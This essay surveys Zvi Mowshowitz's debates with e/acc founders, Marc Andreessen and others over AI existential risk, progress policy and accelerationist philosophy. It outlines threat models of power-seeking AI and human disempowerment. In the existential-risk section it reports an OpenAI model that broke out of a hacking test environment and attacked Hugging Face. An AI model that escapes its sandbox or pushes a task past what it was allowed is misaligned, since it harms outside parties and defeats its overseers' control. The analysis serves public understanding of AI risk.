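# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of effective accelerationism and techno-optimism

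## Mowshowitz, the people he answers and what they disagree about

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, covers artificial intelligence weekly. He believes that advanced AI could kill everyone, and since early 2023 he has devoted much of his writing to answering people who think that worry is mistaken or harmful. Many of them are effective accelerationists (e/acc), members of a movement that began online in 2022 and wants people to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as they can. Others are techno-optimists, who believe that technology and markets are the main source of human welfare and that governments should remove restraints on both. Mowshowitz agrees with both groups about most technologies other than AI.

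Mowshowitz took a mathematics degree at Columbia and played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, entering its Hall of Fame in 2007. He then worked as a professional gambler and equities trader, a career he discussed in *Bet on it*, an interview on the podcast Complex Systems. He had known the arguments about AI for more than a decade but left them to people with stronger mathematics, as he explained in mid-2023 in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*. In 2020 he began writing about Covid. When that wound down, he joked on Twitter that weekly AI posts would replace the weekly Covid posts, and his readers took him up on it.

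Mowshowitz publishes a numbered weekly roundup of AI news, divided into recurring sections. He reads through fixed lists of Twitter accounts and a feed of blogs, deals immediately with anything that takes under two minutes, and sets the rest aside to sort by section later. In the post, he quotes a passage from someone else, comments on it, and moves to the next. In 2023 the roundup ran to more than 10,000 words a week, and by 2026 he was publishing five or more long posts a week. He writes for a small audience, chiefly people at the AI companies and public intellectuals who can pass the ideas on in simpler form. Readers see his opponents' own words, but he selects the passages, and a remark on Twitter is seldom the best statement of someone's view.

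### Growth almost everywhere, restraint at the frontier

Mowshowitz wants more housing, more energy (including nuclear power), freer shipping and faster science. He founded a think tank, Balsa Research, to work on American policies that he considers both terrible and neglected. Its targets include environmental review rules, limits on house building, and the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between US ports for American-built and American-crewed vessels. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he connected this work to AI, saying he thinks people care more about existential risks when they are prosperous and decently housed. In June 2023 he said that if he had a single control over all progress, including AI, he would still turn it up as far as any practical setting allowed, though he granted that in some possible worlds this kills everyone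 sooner. His view that prosperity makes people more cautious is a judgement that is hard to test, since richer societies also fund more AI research.

His exception is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems at any given time and the training runs that produce their successors. He mostly welcomes the tools already in use. In the 2023 interview he called existing language models almost entirely positive and most fears of their misuse overblown. He thought the danger begins when systems approach and then pass human intelligence.

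In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, an interview recorded on 4 August 2026, Mowshowitz proposed limits on training runs and on the computing power that companies may spend on unreleased models. He thought delaying public releases was the wrong approach, because it would only hide what he fears most, a sequence inside a company in which each model trains the next and the cycle shrinks from a month to a week. He opposes laws that prescribe training techniques, because governments are slow to undo a bad requirement. He prefers strict liability, under which a developer is responsible if its AI does something that would be a crime for a person. As an easy first step, he would let the companies make safety agreements without fear of antitrust law. He would start advocating a global pause if AI research became largely automated and self-improving, or if a biological or cyber threat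 arose that nobody could beat by releasing a better model first.

He supports the case for pacing with a thought experiment. Suppose someone in 2020 had offered the world AI models three months behind the frontier in return for a much lower risk of catastrophe. He argues that anyone should accept, because the same future would arrive three months later. The delay would be a tragedy only to someone who expects progress so explosive that every increment matters enormously, and that person has conceded much of the safety case. An accelerationist can dispute his assumptions that slowing down lowers the risk and that the delay would stay at three months.

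### The argument for existential risk

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans or permanently takes control of the future from them. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Mowshowitz presented his argument about this risk to the economist Russ Roberts in EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress*, released on 7 August 2023, and explained it at length in the earlier interview with The Cognitive Revolution. The steps of his argument are as follows.

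1. Developers are likely to build systems that are better than people at achieving goals in general. Software has standing advantages: people can copy it, it runs faster than a brain, and it can draw on far more memory and data.
2. People will give these systems goals, often with the word "most" in them, such as making the most money or making the most people happy.
3. Nearly every goal of that form goes better with more resources and more power, so a strong optimiser will tend to gather both. Selection can have the same effect without any such instruction, because the systems that get people to run more copies of them become the common ones.
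4. Nobody knows how to control the priorities of such a system. Methods that work on weak systems may stop working just when systems become dangerous, and humanity may not get a second attempt.
5. Aligning each individual system would not be enough. People would still have to agree on what to ask for, and many obedient AIs competing on behalf of their owners could still leave humans without resources or influence.
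6. Unless people solve these problems, the default outcome is the death of every human, or a future that humans no longer control and would see little value in.

Failed alignment and ruinous competition are separate routes to the same end, so an opponent has to block both. Mowshowitz's own numbers show how much weight he puts on each. Asked for his probability of catastrophe in mid-2023, he answered, "I say 50% when I have to make a guess." (Public lists of such estimates have him at 70 per cent as of September 2025.) He added that in roughly half of the bad cases alignment would have failed outright, while in the other half people would have solved alignment as they usually understand it and then specified something that doomed them anyway. If failed alignment always ends in catastrophe, the sum is:

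P(catastrophe) = P(alignment fails) + P(alignment succeeds) × P(catastrophe, given that alignment succeeds)

In 2023, he guessed that alignment had a 25 per cent chance of failing. He also guessed that a third of the remaining 75 per cent, where alignment succeeds, would still end badly, which brings the total chance of a bad outcome to 50 per cent.

He used the same structure in August 2026 against the researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, whose estimate had fallen from around 70 per cent to under 5. Dalrymple had come to expect that market feedback would push developers towards training methods that make models good. Mowshowitz replied that a 95 per cent chance of alignment means the chance of catastrophe is at least 5 per cent, but sets no upper limit. Applying the one-third from 2023 to the remaining 95 per cent brings the total to about 37 per cent. The 5 per cent minimum assumes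 that every failure is fatal, and it would be lower if people could notice and repair some misalignment in time.

Mowshowitz does not think the exact risk figure matters much, because few decisions would differ between a 10 per cent risk and a 90 per cent one. He concedes that if the risk were in single digits, one might start to consider taking some chances for the sake of the benefits. This is a larger concession than it may seem, because AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century (the mean was 14.4). Of his leading opponents, LeCun has put the risk under 0.01 per cent and Andreessen at zero.

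The premise most open to challenge is that capable systems will behave as relentless optimisers. Some evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model being tested for hacking ability broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that the attempt mattered much more than how far it got. He said the model would have answered correctly within seconds if asked whether the attack served its user, but it never considered the question. A sceptic could blame the operators, who left the environment connected to the internet and did not check it for a week, and Mowshowitz agrees that they were incompetent. The episode is good evidence that a system can pursue an assigned task far beyond what anyone wanted, but weaker evidence for the gathering of power in step 3, because the model was still working on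 its assigned task.

### The opponents

A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos, announced effective accelerationism in May 2022. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, which tries to do the most good by careful calculation and has long supported research on AI risk. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Jezos admitted that the announcement was partly a joke, but prominent investors and founders soon took notice, and some added "e/acc" to their online names. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and who founded and runs Extropic, an AI chip start-up. Accelerationists call their opponents "doomers" or "decels" (short for "decelerationists"), while Mowshowitz prefers "the worried". The movement's founders do not reject all safety work. One of them, known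 as Bayeslord, called alignment valuable "reliability engineering" but objected to using fear as a guide.

Marc Andreessen, one of the sympathisers The New Atlantis named, co-founded the early web browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He was a general partner there in 2023 and still is. He argues for AI as part of a wider case for technology and markets.

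Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. In 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He left at the end of 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up he founded to pursue an alternative to language models. His disagreement with Mowshowitz is mainly technical, because he expects engineers to be able to build capable systems that stay under control. He is not an ideological accelerationist.

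### The exchanges of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked AI companies in an open letter to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In April LeCun argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, and Mowshowitz published the exchange with his own short replies. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

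Andreessen's first essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, followed in early June. Gordon (2023) reported on 7 June, in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*, that the essay spent some 7,000 words attacking "doomers". Mowshowitz responded within days, puzzled that someone he considered highly intelligent and well-meaning had argued so badly. On 16 October, Andreessen (2023) extended his defence of AI to technology as a whole in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Meyer (2023) gave an early verdict in the title of *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

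A month later, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Many accelerationists blamed effective altruists on the board and treated the dismissal as proof that people worried about AI would wreck a company. Mowshowitz described it in detail as a struggle for control of the board. Forbes then revealed that Verdon was Jezos, and in early December Mowshowitz published a long post on Jezos and the accelerationists. His article on AI safety appeared in Vox on 13 December.

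### Three disagreements

Mowshowitz complained to The Cognitive Revolution in 2023 that people in these debates never know which of twenty unstated points the other person rejects, and that they often end up arguing about something far removed from their original disagreement. Much of the confusion comes from mixing up forecasts, value judgements and views about tactics.

The forecast concerns whether AI systems will surpass people, whether they will seek power, and whether engineers can control them. LeCun's disagreement with Mowshowitz is almost entirely about these questions, which experiments and incidents can in principle help answer.

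Part of the disagreement is about which outcomes are good, which no experiment will settle. The economist Robin Hanson expects that machines very different from us, with few of our values, will eventually replace biological humans. He regards them as our descendants and thinks the alternative is worse. Mowshowitz would call the same event human extinction. The two could agree on everything that will happen and still want opposite policies. Some accelerationists hold views close to Hanson's.

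Some of the disagreement is about tactics, or how to argue in public. A person might take the risk from AI seriously but say nothing because they believe every warning feeds a general hostility to technology. Mowshowitz suspected a similar motive behind Andreessen's first essay, though he was guessing. He shares part of the fear, and told The Cognitive Revolution that a frightened public might demand rules that spoil useful AI and leave the dangerous training runs alone. This is one reason he writes for a few well-placed readers. But worry about how the public will react doesn't support Andreessen's estimate of zero risk, which is a claim about AI itself.

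## Andreessen's techno-optimism and the Dial of Progress

Andreessen's June 2023 essay, titled *AI Will Save the World* in The Free Press's version, deals only with AI. He calls AI quite possibly the best thing human beings have ever created, and expects it to give every child a patient tutor and every scientist a tireless collaborator.

Andreessen makes two main arguments against the fear that AI will cause extinction. First, he calls the fear a category error. He argues that an AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it has no motive to kill anybody because evolution never gave it a drive to survive. Second, he calls the fear unscientific, because the people who hold it offer no testable hypothesis and name no result that would prove them wrong. He explains their influence with a story economists tell about Prohibition, in which Baptists campaigned against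 alcohol on principle while bootleggers profited from the ban. In his version, the bootleggers are AI companies that want government licences to shut out competitors.

The category-error argument does not answer Mowshowitz, because his case does not require a dangerous AI to be alive. It requires only a system that pursues a goal somebody gave it well past the point where its owners would want it to stop, as the OpenAI model did when it attacked Hugging Face. The complaint about testing is harder to dismiss. Researchers cannot test for human extinction by experiment, and Mowshowitz holds that methods which work on weak systems may fail on strong ones, so good results today would reassure him only a little. But researchers can test parts of his argument, such as whether models take actions nobody authorised. Andreessen's forecast that people will stay in control of far stronger systems is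 no easier to check in advance.

### The manifesto and its admirers

In his October 2023 manifesto, Andreessen begins with three sources of economic growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely, because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited. He trusts markets to spread the gains, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2 per cent of the value it produces. He describes AI as a universal problem solver that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and much else. He concludes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* applied the phrase to regulation, but Andreessen's wording is broader and would also cover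 a company that chose to slow down.

Delay does have a cost in lives, and a rough calculation gives its scale. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent every one of those deaths, each year of delay would cost 60 million lives. About 8 billion people are alive, and an AI catastrophe could kill all of them. Counting only people now living, a year's delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

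60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 per cent.

A delay that removed one percentage point of risk would save 80 million lives on average and lose at most 60 million. Andreessen's conclusion requires believing that the risk is close to zero or that slowing down would barely reduce it.

He does not argue for either in the manifesto. He says technology has faced a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" and lists existential risk first among the campaign's names, ahead of sustainability, tech ethics and risk management. He adds that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He comes closest to addressing control when he declares that people have always been the masters of technology and always will be. He also argues that a free market guarantees high employment whatever machines can do, because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading with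 others. The principle implies that people would still have something to trade, but not that their wages would buy enough to live on, which matters if AIs compete with people for land and energy.

The economics writer Noah Smith endorsed Andreessen's manifesto as the kind of blast of enthusiasm needed to shake people out of the gloom of the 2010s, though he had a couple of disagreements and later wrote his own definition of techno-optimism. James Pethokoukis, whose book *The Conservative Futurist* argues along similar lines, wrote in Faster, Please!'s *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find a word he disagreed with. Earlier that year, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the interviewer mostly agreed with Andreessen's view of AI but warned that his own attempts to draw out some of the arguments might not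 satisfy readers. A critic at NonZero Newsletter called both of Andreessen's essays motivational texts for accelerationists, full of sweeping assertion.

### One dial for everything

In June 2023, Mowshowitz was puzzled by what he saw as bizarrely poor arguments about AI from Andreessen and Tyler Cowen, an economist and widely read blogger. Cowen had responded to the one-sentence statement on extinction risk by asking, for instance, why the organisers had not recruited car dealers from Republican states, who have influence with politicians. Mowshowitz respected both men, so he looked for a reason they would argue this way.

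His answer was the Dial of Progress, the idea that public debate cannot handle nuance and that a society has, in effect, a single dial for how freely people can act without permission, whether they are building houses, power stations or AI. If the dial goes up, people build more and grow richer, but with more accidents and upheaval. If it goes down, they are safer in some respects, but growth stalls and civilisation eventually fails. On this view, anyone who warns about AI turns the dial down for everything, whatever they meant to say.

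A believer in the dial can agree that the ideal policy would be progress nearly everywhere, with a narrow exception for things that might kill everyone, but doesn't think anyone can achieve it. The believer expects that politicians who tried to write the exception would produce rules that protect established companies and hamper useful products without addressing the real danger, and that the new mood of caution would do further harm outside AI. On these premises, it makes sense to cheer for progress as effectively as possible, and to care less about whether a particular argument is true than about which way it moves the dial.

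Believers can still work against extinction risk in private, for example by funding technical research or talking to officials who can act without a public campaign. Cowen had supported private technical work, and said in a lecture that he was tired of discussing extinction risk and hesitated to bring it up.

He thought the theory incomplete but partly true, and his main example was Covid. A sensible government would have weighed the burden of each measure against the infections it prevented. Instead, the public mostly got one side that always wanted more restrictions and another that always wanted a return to normal. In March 2020 Robin Hanson proposed deliberately infecting small groups of volunteers and isolating them, so that the virus would spread at a controlled pace. Cowen replied that "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent" and that in practice the proposal would become a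 policy of letting the disease run wild.

Yet the single dial did not determine everything. Over time people became more sensible about masks, cleaning surfaces, and the difference between meeting indoors and outdoors. Mowshowitz credits those who kept saying they supported the sensible version of a measure and opposed the stupid one. Without them, he argues, nobody would have had a reason to choose the sensible version.

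He then made the example harder by supposing there had been strong evidence in 2020 that the virus had a 50 per cent chance of mutating into something that would end humanity unless the whole world suppressed it. Slightly stricter lockdowns would hardly help. Only a bold research programme combined with real suppression would work, and almost nobody was willing to discuss that. Calling for more caution in general would probably bring more of the useless measures. Mowshowitz, who is in roughly the same position on AI, asked what a person who knew all this should have done, and did not claim to know.

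### Two dials and some trades

Mowshowitz would turn up the dial even if there were only one, because prosperous people have a future worth sacrificing for and the slack to experiment, think, and object when something looks wrong. He would much prefer two dials, one for AI capabilities and one for everything else. If housing, energy and medicine were advancing quickly, he thinks enthusiasts would feel less need to push AI whatever the consequences. As he sees it, believers in progress have been losing in those other areas for years and have come to treat AI as their last hope.

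Mowshowitz knew that techno-optimists saw him as a natural ally who kept pushing the Dial of Progress the wrong way. In his view, they were dismissing efforts to keep everyone alive with arguments they should have known were bad, so he suggested some trades.

The first was an honest discussion of whether the one-dial theory is true and what would reduce the danger. He also suggested that worried people put more of their effort into private and targeted work with AI companies and officials, in return for support with that work. Another offer was to ask less often for a slowdown and more often for equal investment in safety. He took this idea from Jason Crawford, a writer on progress, and from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who proposed spending as much on making AI safe as on making it more capable. Mowshowitz granted that even Anthropic's ratio was far lower, but he did not think the proposal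 absurd, because people already spend most of their resources on getting one another to behave.

Finally, the worried would campaign harder for progress in housing, energy, science and everyday uses of AI, and the believers would shift their focus to those subjects too. Believers who disliked talking about extinction could decline to discuss it and say why. Four months later, Andreessen put existential risk at the top of his list of hostile ideas.

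### Objections to the dial

Several readers thought Mowshowitz had been too generous, and that Andreessen and Cowen were doing ordinary motivated reasoning, settling on a conclusion and then finding arguments for it. One pointed out that Andreessen, who wrote a famous call to build, opposes new building near his own home. Others noted that his firm had put billions of dollars into cryptocurrency ventures whose uses he struggled to explain, and that a reputation as a visionary attracts both start-ups and investors.

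The housing example fits the theory poorly, because someone who wanted the dial turned up everywhere would welcome new housing nearby. Self-interest and habit therefore seem at least as likely as a considered strategy to explain Andreessen's positions. The theory fits Cowen better, since he stated its central premise himself in 2020, but a reader remarked that Cowen makes careful distinctions on subjects such as immigration. Mowshowitz replied that the theory allows for some nuance, and that Cowen rightly fears a backlash if immigration advocates go too far.

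Another objection is that the public already uses more than one dial. Most people want strict control of superweapons and don't think of this as opposition to progress. Polling that Mowshowitz discussed that October, in *AI 35 Responsible Scaling Policies*, supports this. Respondents cared about preventing catastrophes and liked mandatory audits and legal liability, but were much less interested in racing China. The polls are evidence against the idea that voters can only hear one message, though they don't show that a narrow law would survive the legislature, since people can tell a pollster one thing and vote on another.

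A third group of readers blamed elites. Early in the pandemic, officials could have said that masks were scarce and that hospital staff needed them most. Instead, many said that masks did not work, and later that they did. On this view, the public could have followed the fuller explanation, but hardly anyone gave it. If so, people who cheer for progress because they think nuance is hopeless are helping to make it that way. Mowshowitz conceded something close to this when he wrote that insisting good policy is impossible can make it impossible.

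The argument for cheering is also weaker for AI than for an industry that regulators have stalled, such as nuclear power, because AI was not stalled in 2023. One reader argued that if machines more capable than people will arrive soon whether the public cheers or boos, booing may delay them a little and would not cause stagnation.

The theory's larger limit is that it concerns motives. Even if Mowshowitz is right about why Andreessen wrote as he did, Andreessen could still be right about AI. Mowshowitz listed Bulverism among the other side's bad habits. This is C. S. Lewis's name for assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how he came to be wrong. Mowshowitz's own essay comes close to Bulverism, since he calls the arguments obvious nonsense and mostly explains why clever people would make them, without addressing Andreessen's points one by one.

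### The answer to the manifesto

When the manifesto came out, Mowshowitz mostly deferred to the political writer Matthew Yglesias. In *AI 35* he wrote that if anyone needed a formal response, Yglesias's Slow Boring post *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy* was the best they would get. He agreed with Yglesias that technology has been hugely good for people and that those who deliberately held it back did great harm. But he added that some technologies are exceptions, including AI, the manifesto's real subject. He called a hostile piece in the Financial Times rather uncharitable. He did not dispute a defender's complaint that many attacks on the manifesto were simply attacks on technology, but he noted that the defender had ignored the good critiques.

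The fallacy in Yglesias's title is to assume that every technological advance is good because technological progress as a whole has brought great benefits. His clearest counterexample is fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. Its makers have become far more productive over the past decade, and he doubts that any techno-optimist in San Francisco is pleased about that. He is as angry as Andreessen about the activists who crippled nuclear power in the 1970s, but he points out that reactors still need some regulation and that shops do not sell nuclear weapons. On AI, he asks readers to imagine that aliens with advanced technology will land tomorrow. He expects that most people would be both excited and frightened, and he notes that ships able to cross the ocean were bad for the peoples of the Americas.

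Some readers defended Andreessen. One told Slow Boring that cheap fentanyl helps anyone with terrible injuries, and that technology can also help treat addiction. Another said techno-optimists never claimed that all technology is good, only that activists and bureaucrats are bad judges of which technologies to allow. This second defence is a good one, and it fits the manifesto better than Yglesias's summary does. Andreessen writes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology creates, so he accepts that technology can do harm.

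He assumes that someone will be around to find the remedy. That has been true of smog, unsafe cars and even fentanyl. If Mowshowitz is right about AI, it would not be true of a system that had killed everyone or taken control. Yglesias's examples show that exceptions exist, but they cannot show that AI is one, and Yglesias says he is not qualified to judge what the AI companies are building. The case that AI is an exception depends on the earlier argument about goals, power and control.

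### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published his own version of techno-optimism in November 2023. He shares Andreessen's belief in a far brighter future and his dislike of stagnation. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead it in the right direction. He called his position d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. It favours speeding up technologies, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, that help people protect themselves without giving any central authority more power over them. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, described the position as a synthesis of ideas that people often think are in tension.

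Buterin treats AI as a special case because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake ours, which puts him closer to Mowshowitz than to Andreessen. His essay was also a small test of the Dial of Progress, since he was offering enthusiasts a position with more than one message. One reader asked how anyone could unite behind a 10,000-word manifesto.

Other readers doubted that the approach would work for AI. Buterin is hopeful because each generation of technology has repaired the damage done by the last, as with acid rain and the ozone layer. People had years to work on those problems, and a superhuman AI might not leave them that time. AI may also favour attackers. Training a system to manipulate people is a fairly simple optimisation problem, while training one to protect them is much harder because someone first has to define manipulation. And if copies of one AI can coordinate more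 easily than a human firm can, the economy may become more concentrated no matter how many people prefer the opposite.

A more hopeful reader replied that much depends on how quickly the returns from extra computing power diminish. If each doubling adds only a fixed, modest amount to what an AI can do, an escaped system would have a limited lead. Defenders with weaker AIs but most of the world's computers and weapons could then contain it, though not if capability grows much faster than that. Even if defenders could contain such a system, d/acc does not satisfy people who, like Mowshowitz, think that some work must also slow down.

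### The claim that interpretability was solved

Andreessen's firm also said in evidence to the British House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, so that people could now see the logic behind their decisions. Mowshowitz discussed this in the regulation section of his roundup. The claim was false. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had produced some promising early results, but no researcher could fully explain how a large model reached its answers, and none can today.

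## What effective accelerationists want, and whether they accept human extinction

Andreessen defends AI by pointing to what it will do for people. The founders of effective accelerationism instead start from physics and treat humanity as one stage in a much longer process. They set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), a list of points published on 10 July 2022, about two months after Jezos announced the movement.

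### Physics, markets and machine minds

The list begins with the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, which proposed that when energy flows through matter, the matter tends to settle into arrangements that better absorb and dissipate that energy. Jezos and bayeslord infer that the universe favours whatever captures the most free energy (energy available to do useful work) and turns it into entropy, or disorder. Living things do this well, and they do more of it when they multiply. Jezos and bayeslord therefore treat evolution as a special case of a physical law, and intelligence as a quicker form of adaptation that helps living things find resources. They hold that consciousness appears once intelligence is large and complex enough.

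They then extend the idea to society, describing companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to the meta-organisms most useful to civilisation. They think no regulator can allocate resources this way, because society is too chaotic to model, information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and a corrupt person at the top can bring down the whole structure.

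Their case for competition also rests on a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Suppose each type of organism or company *i* makes up a share pᵢ of the total and grows at a fixed rate rᵢ, and let r̄ be the average growth rate. The average then rises at a speed equal to the variance in growth rates:

dr̄/dt = Σ pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)²

The average improves faster when the types differ more. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that rules that make everyone behave alike will slow progress.

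The average improves because fast-growing types crowd out slow ones, which is a problem for anyone who hopes the process will protect humans. Suppose companies run by people hold 99 per cent of an economy's capital and grow at 3 per cent a year, while companies run by AI hold 1 per cent and grow at 30 per cent. With continuous compounding, the AI companies hold about 69 per cent after 20 years, and the average growth rate has risen from about 3 per cent to about 22. The human companies are still growing, so the theorem does not predict extinction. But Mowshowitz worries about this same selection effect, which e/acc's founders regard as the driver of progress.

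Several readers asked why anyone should obey the universe, even if the physics is right. One imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. In a discussion titled *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, someone who had listened to Jezos on Twitter described his philosophy as worship of entropy. Another critic pointed out that the laws of thermodynamics don't specify how fast a process should run, and that chemical reactions that release energy too quickly explode.

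Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Jezos account, gave a fuller defence in a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold. He argued that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether a creature will survive, and that maximising pleasure leads to slot machines and drugs. He would rather maximise persistence, measured by the free energy a civilisation captures. His objection to pleasure as a goal is reasonable, but it doesn't show that energy capture is a better one. Someone who wants civilisation to last because of the lives people lead in it has no reason to welcome a larger civilisation without people.

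### The charge of accepting extinction

The founders' notes state that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Jezos and bayeslord expect consciousness to move into machines in order to spread to the stars, and they compare concern for the human form to the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. They also dismiss the fear that intelligent machines might have no inner experience, arguing that such "zombie" minds would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones.

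In his December 2023 post, Mowshowitz wrote that Jezos advocates actions that he himself expects would probably kill everyone, and thinks the result would be good. Mowshowitz based this on Jezos's public statements and was confident that Jezos would accept the description. Yudkowsky had reached the same view. He said he could debate Jezos in principle, but that they seemed to agree about which actions lead to which outcomes and to disagree about whether the outcome was terrible or good.

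Mowshowitz did not extend the charge to the whole movement. He said surveys suggested that perhaps 15 per cent of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorsed the founder's position, and that most of the rest wanted humans to survive but had not thought the matter through. People who display a label on Twitter are hard to sample fairly, so the figure supports little more than the claim that a small minority agreed with the founder.

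Some readers quoted the founding text in reply and said he had misread Jezos. One passed on a friend's argument that e/acc assumes alignment by default, the belief that AI systems will turn out benign without special effort. The friend argued that a person who trusts markets as much as Jezos does will expect them to avoid human extinction, because it would be an enormous economic loss. The friend added that Jezos himself had said he did not expect AI to kill everyone, since a world with less consciousness would be worth less. If an asteroid killed all humans, Jezos would be glad that conscious machines survived, but he could think that without wanting the asteroid to hit. On this reading, the two sides disagree about what AI will do, and Yudkowsky was wrong to call it a dispute over values.

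The founding text supports part of this reply. Jezos and bayeslord do make predictions, and they never predict that AI will kill people. But their reassurance about zombies is only about consciousness, so it would hold in a universe full of conscious machines with no humans. They offer no similar reassurance about people. They also argue that higher intelligence would never have arisen if earlier species had feared the new species that branched off from them, and many of those earlier species are extinct. So in this text they disagree with Mowshowitz about whether humanity's successors would be conscious, which is a prediction, and about whether conscious successors would make up for the loss of humanity, which is a value judgement.

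The zombie prediction has little support, and Jezos and bayeslord give it a single sentence. A sympathetic reader argued that evolution gave people consciousness because it was the shortest route to their abilities, but doubted that happiness brings much of an advantage, so the minds that win out might be conscious and joyless. Another reader pointed out that if the first very capable AI systems are likely to lack consciousness, someone who wants to preserve consciousness has a reason to slow down AI development.

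The market argument is also incomplete, because a company that risks everyone's lives can lose at most its own value, while everyone else bears the rest of the loss. Competition can therefore reward risks that are terrible for the world as a whole.

Another defender of alignment by default rejected the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. One reader answered with a thought experiment in which people put a superintelligent AI that cares about all sentient beings in a simulation and repeatedly ask it what a hypothetical AI devoted to making paperclips would do next. They connect its answers to machines in the real world and erase its memory after each one. The whole system would pursue paperclips ruthlessly even though the AI inside it was kind. The example shows that a dangerous system is possible in principle, which is enough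 to establish the thesis, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce one.

### What Verdon said in 2026

In the Manifold interview, the physicist Steve Hsu put to Verdon the worried side's objection that nothing could compensate for the disappearance of human beings. Verdon said he understood the attachment to humanity, since evolution selects for it, but that one has to step back and see every group as competing to persist. He thought that humans who stay as they are will gradually die out, that others will alter their genes with help from AI or merge with machines, and that some minds will be purely artificial. He said, "I'm just at peace with all these paths happening".

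He also said he wanted people and machines to live in symbiosis, with neither a parasite on the other, and that AI could give people longer and better lives. He thinks today's AI systems have little or no interest in their own survival, and that people create danger by treating them as enemies.

Mowshowitz's charge is therefore too strong if it means that Verdon expects AI to kill everyone and looks forward to it. A weaker charge, that Verdon does not make human survival a condition of AI development, is well supported. When Hsu suggested that worried people might accept all kinds of experiments so long as the risk to humanity stayed very low, Verdon said such a bargain was impossible, because the rare extreme events that people want to prevent are also where breakthroughs come from. He compared the choice to investing, where people who take calculated risks compound their wealth. But an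 investor who runs a 10 per cent chance of ruin every year has only about a 12 per cent chance of having any money left after 20 years. Extinction is also irreversible, so the comparison works only if the chance of it is tiny.

Robin Hanson, whose view is similar to Verdon's, objected when Mowshowitz described him as expecting human extinction. Hanson holds that the machines are our descendants, so in his view the family line continues. Mowshowitz reworded the description, though the forecast itself did not change. The objection was fair, because "accepting extinction" could mean accepting a massacre, a slow fall in births or a gradual merger with machines, and people who would tolerate one of these may be horrified by another. Verdon expects a mixture of the last two and says he wants to avoid a war, so his position should be described with the same care.

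### One label for incompatible views

Mowshowitz argued that e/acc had become so loud by uniting several mutually exclusive positions under one name through a shared dislike of the other side. Other accounts of the movement support this. In *What is up with e/acc*, one writer said that most adherents are apolitical people who like new technology, consider a rogue AI extremely unlikely, and see a ban on AI as much like a ban on penicillin. Someone replied that many adherents, including Jezos, are more interested in AI as the successor to humanity. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a self-described radical libertarian wrote that he had looked for reasons not to adopt the label and found none. He took it to cover biotechnology, cryptocurrency, mind uploading and space settlement as well as AI.

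Some effective accelerationists see AI as a beneficial invention like penicillin, while others see it as the next species. They agree on almost nothing except that governments should not slow it down. Mowshowitz urged adherents with reasonable views to state them and drop the label. This was sensible advice for anyone who wanted to be understood, but it meant giving up the shared label that made the group large.

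He also called e/acc a "Waluigi" to effective altruism's Luigi, meaning that it took its positions by reversing those of its rival. Waluigi is Nintendo's spiteful, inverted version of the heroic Luigi. The founders' accounts support Mowshowitz on the movement's origins. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of a live Twitter conversation, Jezos recalled that he and his friends had bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety". The investor Joe Lonsdale, an admirer, described e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to movements that distrust technology.

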